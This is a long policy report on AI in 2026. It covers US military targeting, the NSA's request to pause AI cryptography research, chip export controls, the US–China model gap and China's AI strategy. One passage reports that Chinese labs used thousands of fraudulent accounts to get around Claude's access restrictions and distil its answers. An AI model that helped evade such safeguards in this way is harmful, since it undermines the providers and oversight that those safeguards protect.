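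Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Palantir has an interest in saying so, but it and the officials could both be right, because software can process an old record as intended and still lead people to attack a school. Former officials told O'Connor that, in the war as a whole, the AI systems mostly did what their makers had programmed them to do, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

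Headlines that the Pentagon "blames AI" therefore go further than the evidence. Armies hit the wrong buildings because of old records long before they had AI. But the officials' account suggests that a person might have noticed the mistake if the work had gone more slowly. The officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven for checks that used to take analysts hours and had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. No public evidence shows whether Claude or Grok handled this target.

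*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early AI-assisted targeting in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians. Supporters of AI targeting often say that it should do so by making strikes more accurate. Harm increased after AI-assisted targeting began, but that does not prove that AI was the cause. The systems were also much older than those of 2026.

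### The NSA and code-breaking research

The Pentagon objected when Anthropic tried to limit how the armed forces could use AI. By late 2026 the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly asking AI companies to limit their own research.

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. AI has become good at finding weaknesses in these problems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two improved attacks that its Mythos model helped find. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

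Other discoveries stayed private. On 2 December the NSA advised organisations to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. The next day, The New York Times reported that weeks earlier the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says the agency also wanted the companies to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA.

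On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses were not "an immediate threat to the public" and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would move their own systems to the new cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. They did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

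Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the findings weaken or break them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google reported similar progress, though less of it.

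Fear of China can justify either pausing the research or continuing it. Some intelligence officials worry that China could steal the research and finish it. The companies answered that "American labs are not the only research labs", which is a reason to continue and warn people early. Who is right depends partly on how soon everyone else can change their encryption, and on whether the companies can keep their findings secret until then. Even a fast move to new cryptography would not protect everything, because a spy who records encrypted messages today could still read them after a later breakthrough.

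VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models much more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the government has been secretly regulating frontier models while publicly opposing robust regulation. The companies may welcome expert help with such dangerous findings, but Tillipman's objection to private deals applies even more strongly to requests that outsiders can't read.

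Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA disputed accounts of a requested pause. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since an agency could ask for a pause in one narrow field without trying to slow AI as a whole.

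## Chip controls, exports and the size of the American lead

Officials who fear that China will steal American research can also try to limit China's access to chips. Since 2022, the US government has used export controls, which are limits on selling listed goods abroad, to restrict China's supply of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It also wants most other countries to buy the same chips, and the two policies increasingly conflict.

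### What the controls cover

A company that wants to send a listed chip to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. For the best chips, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it will almost always refuse. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Nvidia needs an American licence to sell its best chips to China even though TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

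BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell range, has a TPP of about 36,000.

The controls on machines are meant to stop China from making its own replacements. The most important machines come from the Dutch company ASML and use light to print circuits on silicon. China cannot buy the most advanced kind, but it can still buy some of the previous generation, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

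### How much a chip shortage slows a rival

If an American developer trains a model on 100,000 chips in three months, a Chinese developer with 20,000 of the same chips would need 15 months for the same training run, or would have to settle for a smaller one. It would also be able to test fewer ideas before the run and serve fewer customers afterwards.

In May 2025 the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing performance and China had 15%, a ratio of roughly five to one. If China's total grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world's chip supply, China would need about 21 months to reach the American level of May 2025.

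National totals are rough, partly because Chinese companies disclose little about their data centres. The totals also count chips by location, so any chips that a Chinese company such as Alibaba rents in Malaysia don't count towards China's share.

### The rules from 2022 to the H200

The first rule, in October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains. It applied to chips that were both powerful and could exchange data quickly with one another, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required licences for those versions too and extended the controls to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. Nvidia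 then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but plenty of fast memory.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* tightened export controls on chipmaking and extended them to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest of the export controls, hardly took effect. In January 2025, it introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and the first controls on the weights of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

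After Trump decided to allow H200 sales, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into regulation in January. BIS now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily and the B200 does not. Among other things, the exporter must certify that:

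- American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips
- total shipments of the chip to China will be no more than half of those to American customers
- the buyer will keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave

Under the rule, BIS will consider licensing an H200 for a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai but, oddly, will still refuse by default to license the same chip for that company's data centre in Malaysia.

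### Beijing's limits on imports

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then kept most of the chips out. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Washington allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing may approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, according to a report cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If all ten companies had the full allowance, Washington would have approved at least five times as many chips as Beijing.

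By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Epoch AI has estimated that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 15 million Nvidia H100s, which process as fast as H200s. If China had 15% of that, the chips in Hong Kong would have raised its total by about a quarter.

Chinese officials want to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. They reportedly told companies to use the H200 for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. This makes sense because Chinese chips do not yet match the H200, and training a frontier model is harder than running one.

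The shortage shows up in prices. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $920,000, or $115,000 per chip) on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Jensen Huang's resignation, did not say why or for how long. Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November.

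### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. BIS restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, which is tiny by frontier standards. Operators that link several data centres have to count their total TPP. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

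The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on to China. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

Congress may soon make some of this harder to reverse. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that leaders had agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Another, McGuire writes, would ban exports of all ASML machines that use the older "immersion" method. As of early December, the H200 could still be sold legally case by case, and the main obstacles were Beijing's import limits and Nvidia's own halt.

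### Promoting American exports

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for foreign customers, and the government can support those it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The same policy helped American chips reach huge new data centres in the Gulf.

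The idea is that early customers tend to stay. A Brazilian bank that builds its software around Nvidia chips and an American model would have to rewrite and retest much of it to switch to Chinese suppliers. American companies could spend the revenue on research, and Washington would gain influence over countries that relied on American technology.

Brazil is now one of the five countries that need licences, which together have about 600 million people. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the government is still committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The rule exempts qualifying customers with American headquarters as long as the seller reports the transactions, so Microsoft could fill a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could.

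That keeps the chips with owners Washington trusts while still letting foreigners rent them. But a government that wants domestic companies to own its data centres may find Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, easier to deal with. Export promotion is supposed to keep such governments from turning to Huawei.

### How far behind China's models are

The chip gap of roughly 21 months is much longer than most estimates of the gap between models. Those estimates usually compare open-weight models with closed ones. That comparison is a reasonable proxy for the gap between China and the United States, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but it leaves out China's closed models.

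*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day that a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The leading model overall, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The size of the lag depends on the date chosen. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days, and it then grew by a day every day because no open model overtook Kimi. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had sold access to the model since 23 October. Counting from then, China's best public model was only 52 days behind.

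Other researchers have used different tests. Epoch AI compared models on its own general index in the first part of 2026. In October it also estimated the gap in cybersecurity, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had done a few months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight whose questions are secret.

| Estimate | What it measured | Open models' lag |
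|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest one reason for the differences. Developers can train for a public test, or include its questions in the training data by accident, but they can't easily do either with a secret test. If Chinese developers do these things more than American ones, public benchmarks make the American lead look smaller than it is.

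The gap also seems to be longer on harder tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, was four months behind on narrow tests of hacking skills and seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The gap had narrowed from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

Old benchmarks have the opposite problem of eventually becoming so easy that the leading models all score about the same. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* calculates that in December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on the tests then in use, scoring 94.1 points to 95.5. By then OpenAI had released o1, which could reason at length before answering.

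Raschka also warns that laboratories may reach a score privately long before they release the model. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is longer than any of these estimates.

A gap in months can also be expressed as a difference in ability. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a three-month lead means handling tasks about 1.8 times as long, and a seven-month lead means handling tasks almost four times as long. Either lead could matter in a contest between hackers, but neither stops the follower from reaching a dangerous level soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open model GLM 5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

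### How the lead leaks

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all frontier models, in 2017. American companies now publish much less, but secrecy gives them only limited protection, partly because knowing that something works can save a rival a lot of time. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, but DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days after the first version of o1 and published the method it had used.

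**Open weights.** In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the armed forces had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military intelligence work. American open models probably add little to China's capabilities now, because China has better ones. Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open model, was 177 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as China's Kimi.

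American laboratories accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models by training on the models' answers. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions. The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot.

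If each answer was 2,000 tokens long, Anthropic's figure comes to 32 billion tokens. At $25 per million, those tokens would have cost $800,000, far less than developing the same behaviour from scratch. Distillation is a good way to copy skills such as reasoning or using tools, but developers pretrain models on trillions of tokens, so the Chinese companies would still have needed most of the usual data and chips.

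The complaints are plausible, but outsiders cannot check the companies' logs. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in saying that their cheaper rivals copy them. Even if every account was fraudulent, the numbers do not measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

A 2025 CNAS report estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia long played down the problem. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, its CEO, Jensen Huang, said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips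 to China.

Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Senators asked repeatedly about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the more important question was how he had boosted profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

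McGuire explains why Megaspeed should have attracted attention. In October 2023, BIS blocked chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singapore company, and four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it obtained billions of dollars in financing to buy chips, and Alibaba became its main customer. At $40,000 per chip, even $2 billion would buy 50,000 chips, five times the number of H200s that large Chinese companies had each received legally.

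Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies kept supplying it, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Aivres could buy chips without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

Huang told senators that he had not known Megaspeed was diverting chips, and he could not or would not say how many it had received. A Justice Department official has said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. The hearing confirmed that smuggling happens but did little to clarify its scale.

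In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software while working with Chinese start-ups. The case is good evidence that Google's secrets were worth stealing and that an employee could take them, but it doesn't show that anyone in China built a better model with them.

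### Nvidia against the supporters of strict controls

These leaks help explain why people who see the same three-month gap can disagree about whether the controls work. Huang thinks Washington is giving away an enormous market. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he called conceding it "a disservice to our country". If Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips and software, American companies get the revenue and China's chip designers lose customers.

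Kimi is Nvidia's best evidence against chip controls, because it shows that a Chinese company could match a two-month-old American model after four years of restrictions. Beijing's reluctance to import H200s also suggests that it sees dependence on Nvidia as a real weakness.

But that reluctance also undermines the argument for selling, because more H200s can hardly keep China dependent if the Chinese government decides how many its companies may buy.

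Supporters of strict controls can argue that companies would not pay three times last year's price for an old Nvidia server, or rent chips through Singapore, if Chinese chips were nearly as good. Beijing's import limits helped raise that price, so American policy did not cause all of the scarcity. Blackwell servers, which the US bans from China, cost even more, at over 20 million yuan each.

On this view, the small gap between models is a reason to enforce the controls better. Anthropic makes a similar argument about distillation, saying that people mistake copied abilities for proof that the controls have failed. This could be true, but it makes the controls hard to judge, because their supporters can cite a large gap as success and a small one as poor enforcement. A better test would be whether the gap grows after BIS closes a loophole. The November rule makes that test possible, but data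 centres and training runs take so long that the result may not be clear until late 2027.

Tim Scott, the Republican who chaired the Senate hearing, said the race was "not simply about market share". He has the stronger case if AGI is only a few years away. Over a longer period the controls will probably matter less, as China's own chips improve.

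## China's strategy: wide adoption, open models and AI in machines

China needs better chips of its own partly because its government wants AI in almost everything. In its main AI policies, the government asks factories, hospitals, schools and farms to use the technology but says very little about reaching AGI.

### What the official plans ask for

The central policy is the AI Plus initiative, which China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published in August 2025. It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants "new generation" smart devices and agents to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It expects China to have an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

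The percentages are easier to reach than they sound. The State Council's examples of smart devices include phones, cars, home appliances and wearables with AI, and the target doesn't specify whether the percentages refer to people, companies or devices. If a new phone with an AI assistant counts, people replacing their old phones could produce much of the increase without making any factory more productive.

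The policy also covers the supply of data, computing power and trained staff. Universities are to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects. The State Council wants model developers to explore several technical approaches and make training and inference cheaper. Control is another motive, as Chinese officials want to be able to monitor and steer AI use at every level of the economy, according to VandeHei (2026) in *Inside China's mind on AI*.

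DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. The plan encourages researchers to explore paths towards *tongyong* AI, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) treats this as the first mention of AGI in an important national policy document. Xinhua, the state news agency, also used "artificial general intelligence" in its English version, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

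Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina contributor, prefers the translation "general-purpose" and sees a longer-term goal, because the government's 2026 work report omits the term. The commitment is weak under either translation, since the plan has numerical targets for grain production and life expectancy but none for general AI. In a box on brain research, the plan also calls for scientists to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but it sets no date for that either.

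Another contributor, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, finds striking similarities between China's strategy and Trump's AI Action Plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and use, and support open models. They differ most over the role of the state. Washington mainly wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing also wants to organise supplies of chips, computing power and data that don't depend on the United States.

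### How ministries, provinces and companies carry it out

Ministries turn the general policy into plans for their own fields. Officials will pick 1,000 manufacturers as models for the rest, according to CSET's translation of the factory plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. China's planning and energy agencies have written a similar document for power and fuel, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission*.

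Much of the money comes from provinces and cities. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. The finance ministry has also proposed that government buyers treat domestic products as 20% cheaper when comparing bids. A Chinese server priced at 120,000 yuan would count as 96,000 and beat a foreign one at 100,000, although the buyer would still pay 120,000.

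Companies often act on the state's goals before anyone orders them to. Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer also known as Z.ai, adapted its GLM models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because large public contracts in practice require it. Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips. Charles Sun of Yale, writing for DigiChina, argues that the state makes its preferred choices the cheapest ones for firms, rather than telling them which models to build.

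The system can waste a lot of money. Local officials rushed to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or demand. Beijing now wants more control over where data centres are built, and a national network that sends computing work to centres with spare capacity.

Subsidies can also produce too many competitors. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that total profits in China's electric car industry fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024. The decline hurt manufacturers but helped make the cars cheap. Beijing would probably accept the same result in AI.

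### Efficiency, adoption and physical integration

Kyle Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) that Chinese developers are competing in three areas that get less attention in the United States: getting more out of each chip, spreading their models around the world, and putting AI into machines.

Open weights help with the second. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap". Downloads are a rough measure of use, because developers may never run the models they download, and the count leaves out even heavy use of models like Claude, which companies use without downloading.

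The third direction, AI in machines, includes phones, cars and robots. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, for instance to order food. But such phones have had trouble getting access to WeChat and other major apps. In March 2026, robotaxis were running in more than 20 Chinese cities and six American ones.

China also had 2,027,200 factory robots in 2024, more than five times as many as the United States. But China has about four times as many people, so it had only about a quarter more robots per person. Many factory robots repeat fixed movements without AI. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati expects planners to bet heavily on robots and humanoids but sees no guarantee that the bet will succeed.

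Chan thinks American chip controls and smaller budgets forced Chinese developers to work on efficiency. Distillation may explain part of their success, but their technical reports also describe real innovations.

### How to run a large model on fewer chips

An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process each token. Each parameter needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters would need about 800 billion operations per token.

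A mixture-of-experts model can have just as many parameters but use only some of them at a time:

1. In this example, 16 billion parameters work on every token.
2. The other 384 billion form 64 groups of 6 billion, called experts. (Real models have a separate set of experts in each of many layers, but the arithmetic is the same.)
3. For each token, a small network called a router scores the experts and picks the best four, which have 24 billion parameters between them.
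4. The model combines the four experts' results.

Each token therefore uses 40 billion parameters and takes 80 billion operations, a tenth as many. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as running the model, whatever its design, so the saving in training is about the same.

The chips still have to hold all 400 billion parameters, because the next token may need different experts. Developers can shrink the model by storing its parameters less precisely, a technique called quantisation. Using four bits per parameter instead of 16 (two bytes) cuts the model from 800 gigabytes (GB) to 200 GB, but each parameter can then take only 16 values. Suppose a group of parameters lies between −0.7 and 0.7. The developer can store each one as a whole number from −7 to 7, and record once for the whole group that a step is worth 0.1. A parameter of 0.337 is stored as 3, and the chip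 reads it back as 0.3.

| Version of the model | Operations per token | Memory for parameters | H200 chips needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 800 billion | 800 GB | 6 |
| Mixture of experts, 16-bit | 80 billion | 800 GB | 6 |
| Mixture of experts, 8-bit | 80 billion | 400 GB | 3 |
| Mixture of experts, 4-bit | 80 billion | 200 GB | 2 |

The table exaggerates the benefit somewhat. A mixture-of-experts model is usually weaker than a dense one of the same total size, so the saving for equal quality is less than tenfold. Rounding can also make answers worse. Moonshot reduces that problem by rounding during training, so the model learns to work with four-bit numbers.

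Another reason long documents take so much computation is that a model normally compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which could mean 100,000 comparisons near the end of a long report. DeepSeek's V3.2 uses "sparse attention", which selects the earlier tokens most likely to matter. If it selects 2,000, it makes a fiftieth as many full comparisons, though it first has to run a lighter scan to choose them.

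DeepSeek's early mixture-of-experts models were so much cheaper to run that they set off a price war among Chinese developers, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. But such efficiency gains don't necessarily close the gap with the United States. Google researchers helped to develop the modern mixture-of-experts design in 2017, and American laboratories can use whatever DeepSeek publishes. If both sides double their efficiency, a side with five times as much computing power keeps the same relative advantage.

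### How companies earn money from models they give away

DeepSeek has released its models since R1 under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially for free, so a bank that runs them on its own servers pays DeepSeek nothing. Yet business customers are the company's largest source of revenue, according to leaked minutes of an investor meeting described in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. These customers must be paying to use DeepSeek's models through its API.

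They pay because owning the hardware is expensive. The four-bit model in the example needs at least two H200s, or about $230,000 of chips at October's unofficial prices. A firm that used them for two hours a day would leave them idle for the other 22, whereas DeepSeek can fill those hours with other customers' requests. Cloud companies can also use DeepSeek's weights to serve many customers, so DeepSeek can't charge much more than they do.

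In February 2025 DeepSeek published a calculation that serving its models could bring in $562,027 a day, at a profit of 545% over the cost of the chips, which implies chip costs of about $87,000. The income was theoretical because the calculation applied R1's full price to every token, including those that DeepSeek gave away or sold for less. The calculation also left out the costs of research and training.

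More recently, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that "a few hundred million US dollars" of business revenue this year would give the company a solid commercial base. By comparison, Anthropic takes in $300 million in less than two days. Liang's remark comes from Momentum Asia's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), which translates an unofficial record that Liang has not confirmed.

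Liang doesn't expect anyone to make huge profits from models. He thinks China has far too many developers, separated only by time and cost, and that three or four will survive. If technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling API access, which he believes would be enough to support a listed company.

Other companies use free models to sell something else. Alibaba gives away Qwen and rents out the servers that run it, so each firm that builds on Qwen is a possible cloud customer. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before it released the weights. The five-year plan supports open source but doesn't require it, so a company can stop giving its models away. Liang says DeepSeek will probably keep its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

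### What the Chinese armed forces want

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" warfare. Chinese strategists see this as the stage after "informatised" warfare, in which networks connect sensors, commanders and weapons. In the new stage, AI would help interpret the information, choose a response and steer unmanned weapons. The defence publisher Janes reports that the five-year plan prioritises this transition, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned and autonomous systems.

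Most of this doesn't require AGI. A drone that has lost its radio link needs a small, fast model that can recognise a tank and run on the drone's own chip. A general-purpose model would be more useful to a staff officer with thousands of reports to compare. The PLA might therefore gain as much from China's cheap robots and drones as from its best chatbots. But the plan describes what the PLA wants, and outsiders have little evidence of how well its systems would work in a war.

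By the American account, Beijing has accepted some limits in principle. After Trump met Xi in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's brief account of the talks adds little, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

### Whether China is racing to AGI

The claim that China is not racing to AGI is much stronger for the government than for the companies.

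In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Xi sees AI as something that can improve a huge number of industries, while Americans fit each new development into a story about AGI. The official plans support this reading. They set dates for adopting AI in factories and schools, but include general AI as a goal without a date.

In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. It did not call for slowing down AI development. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The warning doesn't show that China plans to build such AI, but it suggests that some people close to the leadership take the possibility seriously.

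A government in a hurry would probably also concentrate its chips in one or two laboratories. Liang complained to investors that China instead spreads them across many companies doing the same work. Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than the bigger internet companies got. The national computing network pools capacity, but its purpose is to use idle data centres, not to train one enormous model.

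Beijing left most of the H200s in Hong Kong although Chinese developers were short of chips. This is the best evidence that China's leaders expect a long contest and want their own chip industry to survive it. They would hardly have left the chips there if they thought AGI was two years away and would decide the balance of power.

Chinese budgets are smaller too. DeepSeek raised $7 billion in its first round of outside investment, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). OpenAI spent about that much every month in the third quarter. Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", but TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that a state-backed chip fund was due to take part in the round. Budgets are weaker evidence than the H200 decision because a company may want to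 spend more than it can afford.

The companies, however, say they are aiming for AGI. Liang said in an interview years ago that "Our aim is still to achieve AGI", as quoted in The Star's *Who is the founder of the AI startup DeepSeek?* (2025). In the leaked transcript he goes further, saying that the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model is to help build the one after it, which he considers the fastest route to AGI. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript when the comments went viral, but it is fairly believable, given the older interview and DeepSeek's suspension of its second funding round within days.

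Liang is not alone:

- **Alibaba.** Chan names its chief executive, Eddie Wu, as another exception to the lack of interest in AGI. In a September 2025 speech, Wu called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal.
- **Zhipu.** Its co-founder Tang Jie sees AI that improves itself as a critical path to AGI, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. The company wants its next model to be "fully self-training".
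- **Moonshot.** Chorzempa told Thompson that it gives its goals as AGI and globalisation. He thinks Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe.

Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*, also describes Chinese developers as trying to close the gap in self-improving AI.

Chinese laboratories can want AGI without racing to build it. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime and spend at least half their time on projects they choose themselves. Chorzempa says the Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, which lets Americans pay for many of the failed experiments. This strategy could still leave China only a few months behind, so Washington would have little reason to feel safer just because Beijing had not planned to come first.

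Some Chinese scientists also expect a different route to human-level AI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that they tend to expect it to develop gradually through contact with the physical world, helped by China's robot industry. Liang, by contrast, thinks AI will first learn to improve itself and then solve robotics.

A secret state programme is possible. By the estimates behind the chip gap, 100,000 H200s would be only about 4% of China's AI computing power, and ordinary data centres could house them. Experienced researchers would be harder to hide, because they would have to leave well-known companies or stop publishing. The chips in Hong Kong are also evidence against such a programme, because it would need them more than anyone else would.

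On present evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and their government supports AI generally without having organised a sprint. Some developments would be good reasons to change that view:

- Beijing lets in the H200s and gives a large share of them to one laboratory.
- The government merges leading teams or sets a date for AGI.
- The "ultra-large" computing clusters that the five-year plan explores become a single site big enough to train a frontier model.
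- Companies stop releasing their best models, and their senior researchers disappear from public work.

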